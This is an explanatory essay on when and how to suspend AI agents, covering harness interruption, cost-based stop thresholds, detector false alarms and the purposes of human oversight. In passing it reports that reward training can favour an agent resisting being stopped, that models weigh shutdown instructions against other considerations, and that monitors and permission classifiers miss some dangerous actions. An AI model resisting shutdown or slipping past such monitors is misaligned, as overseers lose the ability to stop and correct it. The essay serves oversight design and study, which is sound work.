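# Triggers for Suspending an AI Agent, and How They Can Be Gamed

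## What suspending an AI agent means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in many steps, usually through software tools. It can run code, search files, send messages or move money. Suspending an agent means halting its actions, either temporarily (a pause) or permanently (a shutdown). Because an agent does much of its work with nobody watching, someone has to set a rule beforehand for when to suspend it. This rule is the agent's trigger. Some triggers are crude, such as a limit of a hundred steps per task. Others rely on a second program that reads each planned action and scores how risky it looks.

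Lawmakers have paid more attention to whether a system can be halted than to when it should be. The European Union's AI Act requires that the overseer of a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". But the Act does not settle who may order a halt or on what evidence, as the legal scholar Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

Agents now work for so long, and in such large numbers, that people cannot fill this gap by watching them. Udinmwen (2026) reported in November, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that according to the AI company OpenAI's figures, its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Such figures express a task's difficulty in human working time, and Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against reading them as the time an agent can safely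 spend unattended. A figure more directly relevant to supervision is that, by September 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, stressed that this counts running time and not results, but an overseer would have to sit through that running time.

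### The cycle of actions

A language model by itself produces nothing but text. An ordinary program around it, which engineers call the harness, turns the text into action. Suppose a firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. Its work runs in a cycle much like the one that Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes:

1. The harness sends the model the task, the record of what has happened so far and a list of available tools: read the invoice inbox, look up a purchase order, send a payment.
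2. The model replies with a proposed action, say a payment of $4,000 to a paper supplier.
3. The harness checks whether its rules allow the action and, if they do, runs the tool, which sends the instruction to the bank.
4. The tool returns a result ("accepted"), and the harness adds it to the record.
5. The cycle starts again, until the model replies that the work is done or some limit ends the run.

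An AI agent can be suspended because its model and harness do separate jobs. According to Perez, a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. That program is conventional software, so the firm can stop it by conventional means, such as revoking the agent's password, closing its account or cutting its connection, even if the model goes on producing text. Zhu and Cai similarly separate model from harness when they describe an agent as a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it acts and U the user or institution that delegates the task. The invoice agent can be halted in H, where the harness blocks the payment tool, or in E, where the bank rejects the instruction. An instruction in M's prompt to stop when asked is weaker than either, since it depends on how the model responds.

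### Where a halt takes effect

The effect of a halt depends on when it arrives in the cycle. *Sema Code* (2026), which describes a system for running programming agents, handles four cases. If the halt arrives after the model has proposed actions but before any has begun, the harness marks them all as cancelled. If it arrives just before a particular tool starts, the harness skips that tool. If it arrives while a tool is running, the harness has to deal with an action already under way. If it arrives after the tools have finished, the harness can only discard what is incomplete and not start another round. For the invoice agent, a halt before the payment tool starts keeps the money in the account, but a halt after the bank has replied comes too late to stop that payment.

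How often the harness checks for a halt also matters. Checking once per cycle adds little overhead, but a model can propose several actions in one reply, so ten payments might go out between checks. Joshi therefore recommends checking before each tool starts and before each new request to the model.

Even frequent checks do not stop an action that has left the harness. Joshi tested this on his own harness by interrupting a 30-second command. In all three trials, the harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work. Three trials on one program cannot show how common the fault is, but they do show that a record of a successful stop can be false. *Agentao* (2026), a harness that lets a user cancel a whole task or a single tool call, has a related gap because its cancellation signal reaches only the tools that support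 it. A bank's payment system is outside the firm's control. Once it has accepted an instruction, halting the agent does not recall the money. If the agent has handed part of the work to a second agent, stopping one may leave the other running.

### Approval, pause, redirection, shutdown and reversal

People use "stopping" an agent to mean several different interventions. Only pause and shutdown are suspensions in the strict sense, but a trigger can set off the others too, and the choice of intervention determines what a firm has to deal with afterwards.

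**Approval** holds back a single action until a person agrees to it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of every action by default, but many users switch this off as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets both trends as a shift from checking each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The data come from one product, used overwhelmingly for software, where mistakes are often easy to repair. If the pattern holds elsewhere, oversight will depend less on approval and more on whatever alerts a person to step in.

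**A pause** halts the agent and keeps its state so that it can resume. Resuming is difficult because the record may not include the last thing that happened. If the agent is paused after a bank receives its instruction to pay a supplier but before the bank confirms the payment, the agent has no record of whether the payment went through and may pay twice when it resumes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run persistently, lists duplicated irreversible actions among the failures that follow a restart, along with the revival of permissions that the agent had already used up. Joshi's remedy, designed for crashes, also applies to pauses. The harness logs each action with outside effects before starting it, and on resumption tells the model that the outcome is unknown and that it should check before repeating the action.

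**Redirection** changes the task while the agent keeps working. Halfway through a run, the finance manager might tell the agent to leave out the paper supplier until she has phoned them. The message can take effect only when the harness next passes it to the model, and even then the model may not act on it properly. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six strong models on web-navigation tasks, and added to, revised or withdrew part of the request midway. The agents often kept acting on assumptions that the new instruction had overturned. Pausing the agent before redirecting it is slower, but it prevents further payments while the manager checks that the change has registered.

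**Shutdown** ends the run. This is simple when little is in progress, but Perez contrasts an escalator, which is generally safe to stop at once, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release that the operators hoped to prevent. Engineers and lawyers therefore speak of halting in a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm. For the invoice agent, that might mean the firm's ledger agrees with the bank's, no payment instruction is waiting in a queue, and the agent can no longer access the account.

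**Reversal** undoes effects that have already occurred, and a halt does not accomplish it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) draws the line between the information an agent has accumulated and the changes it has made in the world. Restoring yesterday's copy of the invoice agent brings back yesterday's information and leaves yesterday's payments exactly where they are. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the earlier situation exactly:

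- someone must have recorded that situation in full;
- the party undoing the action must already have the power to put it back without anyone else's help;
- no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime.

A payment to a supplier fails on the last two. The remaining option is compensation, a further action, such as a refund, that leaves a limited difference the firm is willing to accept. Waghmare and Sufi caution that a refund alone does not show that the consequences have ended. If a mistaken payment leaves the firm short on payday, its workers are still paid late even if the money comes back a week later.

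Ways to reverse an agent's actions are also scarce. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* coded, 27 offered any rollback mechanism. Irreversible actions may be rare in current use, since Anthropic put them at 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled, based on Claude's classification. But nearly half of those calls were for software engineering. An agent that only sends money has a very different mix of actions, and for that agent the timing of the halt matters far more than any later repair.

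### The vocabulary of triggers

Suppose the firm now adopts a rule that the harness pauses the invoice agent and notifies the finance manager once the agent has sent more than $50,000 in a day. The whole rule is the **trigger**, which consists of a signal, a threshold and a response. The **signal** is what the trigger measures, in this case the total sent that day. The **threshold** is the value at which the trigger fires, here $50,000. The response is the pause and the notice. The finance manager is the **overseer** because she has the power to suspend the agent, though an institution or another program can also be an overseer.

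The firm supervises the agent to keep money from going to people it does not owe, and to leave unusual payments to the manager's judgement. Nobody can measure how much money is being wrongly paid while the payments are going out, so the firm watches the daily total, which any accounting program can calculate. The total is a **proxy**, a signal that stands in for what the firm cares about because it is easier to measure.

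Even when the trigger works exactly as the firm wrote it, it can produce two kinds of error. On the last day of the quarter, the agent might have $63,000 of genuine invoices to pay. It passes the threshold and pauses, so suppliers wait for money the firm owes them. This is a **false stop**, a suspension when nothing was wrong. On another day, a fraudster posing as the paper supplier sends a $4,000 invoice with new bank details. The agent pays it, and the trigger does not fire because the day's total is only $21,000. This is a **missed stop**, a failure to suspend when something was wrong.

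A suspension trigger that looks sensible could easily miss an agent's mistakes. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for profit. The machine had lost money by the end of the month, after Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A cap on daily spending might never have fired, because buying stock was part of the job and the loss came from the prices. A trigger that compared each sale price with the item's cost would have had a better chance of catching the problem.

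Failing to stop a machine and stopping it needlessly can both cause harm, even when the machine is simple. Perez describes a case from February 2026 in which a man fell and became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button needlessly can also injure people, because the steps halt under riders who do not expect it.

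### Expected value, policy and reward

Arguments about triggers rely on a few ideas from decision theory and machine learning. The **expected value** of a choice is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the outcomes have values v₁, v₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … . For example, paying a $10,000 invoice that has a 5% chance of being forged carries an expected loss of 0.05 × $10,000 = $500, so a $200 check that always catches a forgery is worth making. If the chance of forgery is 1%, the expected loss is only $100, and the check costs more than it saves.

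An agent's **policy**, in the technical sense, is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation it may meet, or how likely it is to take each possible action. "Pay if the invoice matches a purchase order, otherwise ask the manager" is a policy. In an agent built on a language model, nobody writes down the whole policy; it results from the model's numerical parameters and the harness.

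**Reward** is a number that a training process assigns to an agent's behaviour, such as one point for each invoice it pays. The people who run the training choose what earns reward, and their choice may fit the firm's aims well or badly. With one point per payment, the agent earns as much for paying a forged invoice as for paying a genuine one.

In **learning from reward**, or reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and training adjusts its policy to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. Over many rounds, this tends to raise the expected total reward. If a pause cuts off further reward, training can therefore favour behaviour that makes pauses rarer, including resistance to being stopped.

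## The parts of a trigger and where to set its threshold

The rule that pauses the invoice agent at $50,000 a day specifies a signal, a threshold and a response. A complete trigger also specifies who may fire or overrule it and what must happen before the agent resumes. If the firm never decides these, the first time the rule stops the agent by mistake, payments may stay paused until the finance manager returns from holiday, because nobody else knows whether they are allowed to restart them.

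Claude Code has a trigger with all five parts. In its "auto mode", a second model, called a classifier, checks potentially damaging actions before they run and blocks those the user does not seem to have authorised. The agent may then try another way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the signal is the number of blocks, and the threshold is three in a row or twenty in a session. The response is to stop the model and hand the decision to the user, or to end the process if no user is present. The user can then let the work continue, within limits. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

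A signal covers only some of what an agent does. The classifier does not check edits to files inside the project folder, because users can review them later, so a harmful edit there never counts towards the threshold. Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of a small sample of real dangerous actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because of the unchecked edits.

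A person with the authority to stop an agent may not use it when they should, either. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so the gap may be smaller among people guarding their own systems.

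### Perez's four dimensions and four cases

Perez analyses stopping along four dimensions. *Technical affordances* are the stops that are physically possible, with their speed and side effects. *Interruption authority* is the power to order a stop. *Epistemic triggers* are the evidence that justifies one, which corresponds to the signal and threshold here. *Epistemic standing* concerns whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop. Perez applies these dimensions to four cases:

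| Case | Possible stop | Who may stop it | Evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | A button with immediate and generally safe effect | Anyone present | A hazard anyone can see | Any bystander's |
| Process plant | A staged shutdown, since an abrupt one is dangerous | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Thresholds fixed in advance | Certified experts' and officials' |
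| Railway | Cords, brakes and signals that need coordination | Passengers raise an alarm; drivers and controllers can also stop trains | Different signals for different people, set out in rule books | Passengers' and staff's |
| Agentic AI | Partial halts at several sites | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for one part | Largely the firm's own judgement, which the system can corrupt | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

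A trigger may need two responses to the same signal, depending on what the agent is doing. On current trains, for example, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where passengers can leave safely. Similarly, a trigger could halt an invoice agent immediately if it is between payments, but let it finish recording a payment that the bank has already accepted.

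In a process plant, the worker who notices a danger may have no power to act on it. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the operator in charge order one. The invoice firm could let any clerk who spots a forged letterhead pause the agent, but let only the manager shut it down or restart it. The firm would also have to verify who is giving the order. Perez cites an agent that deleted its own files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

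An AI suspension may have to be much broader than the one ordered. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent's next action is harmful. Suppose a false stop costs C, a missed stop costs L, and correct decisions cost nothing. Letting the action go then has an expected cost of pL, and suspending the agent has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Suspension is cheaper when

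pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to **p > C/(C + L)**.

For the invoice agent, suppose a false stop costs $50 in staff time and late fees, and a missed stop sends a fraudster $20,000 that the firm never recovers. The firm should stop a payment when the probability of fraud is above 50/20,050, or about 0.25%. It should therefore stop even a payment that is 99.7% likely to be genuine.

Doctors have long had the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the formula above.

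Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the classic rule assumes the probability and the consequences are independent. Payments can violate this assumption because a fraudster may ask for more than an honest supplier would, which raises p and L together. The firm can partly correct for this by calculating L for each payment. If the possible loss is $200, the threshold rises to 50/250, or 20%. A single cutoff on a risk score would be too strict for small payments or too lax for large ones.

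A slightly different rule applies if the firm pays for a human review whether or not the agent was wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that the agent should then hand over a decision when its probability of error exceeds the review cost divided by the error cost. With a $50 review and a $20,000 error, this threshold is again 0.25%. The two rules differ more when the costs are closer. If an error costs $100, the threshold is 33% under the earlier rule and 50% under this one.

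Both rules need calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. Small errors matter when the threshold is as low as 0.25%. If the agent understates the risk by one percentage point, it will let through payments with up to a 1.25% chance of fraud. The expected loss on such a payment is up to $250, while a false stop costs $50.

Language models are poor at such estimates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, along with the likely accuracy of a prediction. One model tended to hand decisions over only when accuracy fell below about 53%, while others did so even above 90%. Neither size nor model family predicted the difference. Training one model to calculate the expected costs step by step made its choices almost perfect when it was given the accuracy figure. Without the figure, it generated its own, and its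 score fell to about 84%. The hard part for a designer is obtaining p, because the calculation is easy to teach.

### Rare harms and frequent false alarms

A detector's alarm is evidence of harm, and how strong that evidence is depends on how common harm was to begin with. Suppose the invoice agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

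- true alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5;
- false alarms: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000;
- share of alarms that are right: 9.5/1,009.5 ≈ 0.94%, or about one in 106.

Axelsson (1999) made this point about software that looks for intruders in computer networks, arguing in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate limits the software's usefulness because intrusions are rare.

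Detectors for AI agents have the same difficulty. *StepShield* (2026) compared two of them on a test set in which 8.1% of cases involved an agent going beyond its instructions. One caught 95% of these cases and the other 86%, but the first wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless cases and the second 78%. As a result, 60% of the first detector's alerts were right, compared with 9% of the second's. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined rarer events, in which an attacker's planted instructions take over an agent. When 2% of runs contained an attack, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for each true one. If only 0.1% did, 0.4% of its alerts would be right.

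An alarm that is nearly always wrong can still be worth obeying. Only 0.94% of the invoice detector's alarms are correct, but that is well above the 0.25% threshold. Obeying them costs the firm about $50,000 in false stops and saves $190,000 (9.5 correct stops at $20,000 each). If a missed stop cost only $2,000, the threshold would be 2.4% and the firm should ignore the alarms.

C depends on how the agent reacts to an alarm, so designers need to measure it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested the effect of a monitor that interrupts a model's reasoning to make it reconsider a step. In some cases the monitor could be right less than 30% of the time and still improve results overall. But Llama-3.1-8B often abandoned correct reasoning after a false alarm, so for that model the monitor had to be right at least 56% of the time.

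C can also rise with the number of alarms. If the 100,000 actions take a month and each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the finance manager has more than five hours of reviews a day. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold according to how many alerts a team can handle. This fits the cost formula if C includes the work that each additional alarm displaces. The formula also assumes that a stop prevents the harm, which is doubtful if a tired manager approves almost everything, as Anthropic's testers did. Long runs make this worse because false alarms add up.

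### When stopping does damage

The formula so far assumes that no damage occurs when the overseer stops a harmful action. If damage D still occurs, stopping saves only L − D, and the threshold becomes C/(C + L − D). If D is at least as large as L, stopping is never worthwhile.

Suppose halting the invoice agent halfway through a batch leaves the accounts in disorder and costs $5,000, whether or not the payment was fraudulent. With C and D both at $5,000 and L at $20,000, the threshold rises from 0.25% to 25%, so an alarm that is right once in 106 times no longer justifies this kind of halt.

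A safety measure can itself cause harm. In July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil stood unattended on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters put out a fire in its lead locomotive and, Perez recounts, shut the engine down as railway instructions directed. The air brakes then lost pressure and the train rolled into the town, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it has stopped. Raising the threshold for shutting off a burning locomotive would not have helped, because the firefighters had good reason to act.

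*SentryBench* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents in public-safety work. Its scenarios include attacks that an agent should resist and real emergencies in which it must act. An agent that refuses every suspicious request could do well on the attacks but fail to respond to an emergency. More caution reduces total harm only if it prevents more harm than it causes by blocking necessary actions.

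Blocking a single action usually does less damage than stopping a whole run. In Claude Code, a false block usually leads to just one retry, which lowers C. But the agent may cause the same harm on its next attempt. *agent-risk* (2026) studied two such gates using records of 7,200 runs in which no gate had intervened. A firm that assumed each block would end the run would have approved a gate that failed the firm's safety standard in live runs. Predicting the harm accurately required rerunning the agent from the points where a gate would have blocked it.

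### When a pause buys information

The basic formula allows only two choices, but an overseer can often take a third, which is to pause the agent and investigate. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes a similar case in medicine, where the option of a test splits one treatment threshold into two. Below the lower threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Between the two, the doctor tests, and above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing.

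Suppose a $10 phone call to the supplier always reveals whether an invoice is genuine. Calling costs less than letting the payment through when p exceeds 10/20,000, or 0.05%. It costs less than shutting the agent down when (1 − p) × $50 exceeds $10, which means p is below 80%. The firm should therefore call when p is between 0.05% and 80%.

If the call is less reliable, the range in which calling is best is much narrower. For a call that misses one fraud in ten and wrongly casts doubt on one genuine invoice in twenty, the alarm's chance of being right must be between about 0.07% and 1.8%. Above 1.8%, the risk of false reassurance outweighs the harm of an immediate shutdown. An alarm that is right 0.94% of the time falls inside both ranges, so the manager should phone before deciding.

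*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) presents a gate that makes this choice for agents that rely on stored information. The gate compares the expected losses from acting, abstaining and running another check. It also sets a separate limit on the probability of a severe loss, so it can block an action even when the average loss is low. A firm that could not survive one very large fraudulent payment would need such a limit, because expected value treats that loss the same as many small ones adding up to the same amount.

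### When harm builds up over harmless-looking steps

A trigger that judges actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. For example, the invoice agent might add a new supplier, change its bank details and then raise its payment limit. Each step is ordinary bookkeeping. Perez calls a similar case the "drifting assistant", in which the agent moves beyond its task by reasonable steps, none of which justifies a stop on its own.

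The threshold formula still works if p is the probability that the whole run will end in harm, given everything the agent has done so far. Suppose the odds of fraud start at 1 to 10,000, and each of the three steps is three times as likely in a fraudulent run as in an honest one. One step raises the odds to 3 to 10,000, far below the 0.25% threshold. All three multiply the odds by 27, giving a probability of about 0.27%, just enough to suspend the agent. But multiplying like this is valid only if the steps are independent evidence. Honest staff often make all three changes when they register a new supplier, so the third step adds little evidence of fraud once the first two have occurred.

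Several monitors try to assess a run before the harmful step. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests them on 1,000 runs, arranged in pairs that approach the same task ethically and unethically. Each run stops before anything openly wrong occurs. In one example, an academic publishes admissions criteria, revises the scoring and discusses how applicants fit with faculty, to prepare for favouring chosen candidates. The benchmark uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of alarms that are right. People averaged 0.907, excluding annotators who scored below 0.3. Gemma3-27B, a general model, reached 0.839, but three specialised safety classifiers scored between 0.175 and 0.261. Half of the benchmark's runs are bad, a far higher share than in real use, so flagging every run would score 0.667.

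Early detection also causes false stops. *DreamGuard* (2026), which carries weak signs of risk forward from step to step, intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of cases on one benchmark. That figure does not measure how often DreamGuard would interrupt harmless runs. *AgentForesight* (2026) measured false alarms by models auditing unfinished runs. GPT-4.1 raised a false alarm in 86% of safe runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 43%. A small model trained for the task did so in only 2.4%, and it identified the right step in about 60% of unsafe runs.

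Even a well-calibrated estimate of an agent's chance of failing doesn't determine when to stop it. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) studied agents that turn medical questions into database queries. A simple cost formula determines whether to withhold a finished answer, but there is no equivalent formula for stopping an agent partway through, because an agent that looks likely to fail may still recover.

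A firm can prohibit some sequences of actions without estimating a probability. For example, it can forbid an agent that has read confidential records from sending anything outside the firm during the same session. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) uses this example to argue that a trigger must track earlier actions, since reading and sending may each be allowed on its own.

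### Graded responses

Tallam also argues that a choice between allowing and denying an action is too coarse. The architecture replaces it with six "interruption primitives", which could apply to the invoice agent as follows:

- **Pause:** the agent waits while the harness confirms that it still has permission to pay.
- **Escalate:** the agent waits while the finance manager decides about an unusual invoice.
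- **Narrow:** the agent keeps working but can pay only into bank accounts the firm has already verified.
- **Modify:** the harness changes the proposed action, for example by replacing an account number with a protected reference.
- **Defer:** the payment goes ahead only once a stated condition holds, such as a matching delivery record, with a deadline after which the system reconsiders.
- **Rollback:** the system returns the agent to an earlier saved state and tries to compensate for what it has done since.

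The first two responses and deferral hold the agent back, while narrowing and modifying let it continue. These responses can apply at seven points, from the agent's first plan to the final record of what it did. The most important boundary is the moment an action takes effect outside the system, because after that the firm can only compensate for the effects. Tallam argues that the six responses cover every intervention a firm needs, but offers no formal proof. The list omits shutdown, although an indefinite pause comes close.

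The threshold formula extends to these options. The firm estimates what each response costs when nothing is wrong and how much harm remains when something is wrong, then picks the response with the lowest expected total. Suppose that narrowing the invoice agent's permissions costs $5 in delays and prevents 90% of the loss from fraud. If one alarm in 106 is correct, the expected costs after an alarm are about $188 for letting the payment go through, $50 for shutting the agent down, $31 for the unreliable phone call and $24 for narrowing permissions.

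*AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) advises policymakers to look for the least disruptive intervention that will halt an incident, but accepts that an agent that has escaped its controlled environment may require a much broader one, such as cutting off many network connections. The expected-cost rule can favour an even milder response. Narrowing leaves a tenth of the loss, but its expected cost is lower than that of shutdown until the probability of fraud reaches about 2.2%.

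## Whether a trigger must follow from the purpose of oversight

A firm can use the cost formula to work out when to stop an agent only after it has decided what counts as a loss. If an agent pays a genuine $9,000 invoice without asking anyone, it does no damage to a firm that cares only about stolen money. But if the firm also wants its finance manager to decide on large payments, the payment is a failure of oversight.

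There is a mostly sound argument that a firm should first decide what oversight of the agent is meant to secure, and then derive the trigger from that purpose. But the argument proves less than it seems to, and triggers worded in terms of a purpose can be vague.

### What oversight may be for

Laws often require a person to supervise an automated system without specifying the person's role. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers should define that role first, then regulate the system around it. Otherwise, a mixture of people and machines "can exacerbate the worst of each" (quoted in Perez). The roles they describe include correcting errors, acting as a backup when the system fails, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected, and making someone accountable.

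Four purposes affect the choice of trigger most. For each, the table lists a possible trigger for the invoice agent and an event that the other three triggers would miss.

| Purpose | Trigger | Event that only this trigger catches |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Pause when the probability of fraud exceeds the cost-based threshold | A well-forged $4,000 invoice that matches a purchase order |
| Correcting the agent's errors | Pause when a clerk finds mistakes in two of the last hundred payments | The agent overpays two genuine suppliers by a few cents |
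| Keeping decisions with authorised people | Pause before any payment above $5,000 | A genuine $9,000 invoice from a long-standing supplier |
| Accountability | Pause when the harness cannot record who authorised a payment | The log fails while the agent is paying small, genuine invoices |

A mistake can matter even when it costs almost nothing. Overpaying by a few cents would never justify a $50 stop by itself, but it is evidence of a fault that might misplace a decimal point in a larger payment tomorrow.

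The authority trigger doesn't require an estimate of how likely fraud is. The loss in this case is the agent making a decision that belongs to the manager, which is certain to happen if the agent pays the $9,000 invoice without asking. In the threshold formula, p is therefore 1 for any payment beyond the agent's authority and 0 for any payment within it.

It is easy to create accountability that exists only on paper. If the manager's name is logged beside 400 payments that she had no time to read, she can be blamed for them even though she didn't make a decision about them. Crootof, Kaminski and Price borrow the term "liability sponge" for someone in this position. A firm that wants real accountability could add a trigger that pauses the agent when approvals arrive faster than anyone could read the invoices.

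The purpose also affects who should receive the alert. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A clerk who receives a fraud alert but cannot block payments lacks the necessary power. If the clerk also earns a bonus for every invoice that goes out on time, their intentions may not fit the role. A well-chosen signal and threshold cannot make up for either problem.

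### The case for deriving triggers from a purpose

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Suspending an agent has a cost, such as staff time, late fees or work left half done.
2. Only something that oversight is meant to protect can justify that cost.
3. A signal unconnected with what oversight protects will fire when nothing is at stake and stay silent when much is.
4. Designers should therefore derive triggers from the purpose of oversight, and revise them when the purpose changes.

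Statistical independence makes the third premise exact. If a signal is independent of harm, harm is as likely when the signal fires as at any other time. If the firm paused the invoice agent whenever an invoice number ended in 7, the trigger would fire about 10,000 times in 100,000 actions and catch, on average, one of the 10 frauds. At the earlier prices, the firm would spend about $500,000 on false stops to save $20,000, and would miss the other nine frauds. If fraud were common enough for these stops to pay for themselves, stopping every payment would too, so the signal would still add nothing.

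The second premise holds as long as each trigger has a purpose of its own, which need not be catching wrongdoing. Random checks therefore don't refute it. A firm might halt its agent at an unannounced time each month to confirm that the stop works. The timing would have no connection with fraud, but the check would help keep the means of suspension in working order.

The premises support only a weaker conclusion, that someone must be able to justify the trigger by its purpose, however the firm chose it. Suppose the firm copied its $50,000 limit from a competitor without much thought, and high daily totals happen to be a good sign of fraud. The trigger is then worth having, even though nobody derived it from its purpose.

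A firm that derives its trigger and records the calculation can redo it when circumstances change. If the firm starts paying wages through the same agent, its oversight must also protect staff from being paid late. A false stop might then cost $2,000 instead of $50, which would raise the threshold from about 0.25% to 2,000/22,000, or about 9%. A firm that had only copied the old figure would have no way of knowing whether it still applied.

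### The tracking condition

A connection that held in the past may not hold in future. If every fraud the firm has suffered arrived on a Friday, a trigger that pauses the agent on Fridays would have caught them all, but it would miss a fraudulent invoice sent on a Tuesday.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set a stricter test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons. They argue that people have meaningful control over a system only if it meets two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the *tracing* condition, its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for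 it.

We can test whether a trigger tracks the reason for stopping by changing that reason while holding everything else fixed. Putting a fraudster's bank details on a genuine invoice creates a reason to stop but leaves the day's total unchanged, which is why the $50,000 limit did not catch the fake $4,000 invoice. Adding genuine invoices raises the total without creating a reason to stop, which is why the limit caused a false stop at the end of the quarter. A signal based on comparing the bank details with those the supplier has confirmed by phone would change in the first case but not in the second.

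The daily total tracks the most that the firm could lose in a day, so it is a sensible trigger for a firm that wants to survive its worst day but a poor one for catching forgeries. Judging whether the trigger is suitable requires knowing the firm's purpose as well as the number.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their conditions to the whole arrangement of people and machines, so no single trigger has to track every reason for stopping. A spending cap, a check on bank details and an attentive manager may together track them all. The test is most useful for finding reasons that none of them tracks.

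### Whether an overseer must give reasons

One objection is that the owner of a machine should be able to switch it off without explaining why. If an agent is told to stop whenever continuing would be harmful, it can reply that a particular payment is harmless, and its manager may have to argue with it while the money goes out. Experiments on shutdown give this worry some support. Perez concludes from them that a model treats even a firmly worded instruction to allow shutdown as only one more consideration to weigh.

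The objection is right about the manager's power to stop the agent, but an automatic trigger is written in advance and may fire hundreds of times without anyone making a decision. The firm therefore needs a reason for choosing $50,000 over $5,000, and it owes that reason to its staff, suppliers and auditors, but not to the agent. When the trigger fires, the harness compares two numbers and blocks the payment tool, so there is nothing to debate. Perez recommends that an agent be unable to judge whether a valid stop command binds it or to disable the means of enforcing that command.

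A rule can also let a person stop a system first and justify it later. Under London's railway byelaws, a person can be fined for activating an emergency system "without reasonable cause", but doesn't have to prove the cause first. Similarly, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to halt an AI system after certain incidents. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. South Korea's law on emergency shutdown is weaker in this respect, because recipients of a request must comply only "in the absence of good cause", so they could dispute the request before complying.

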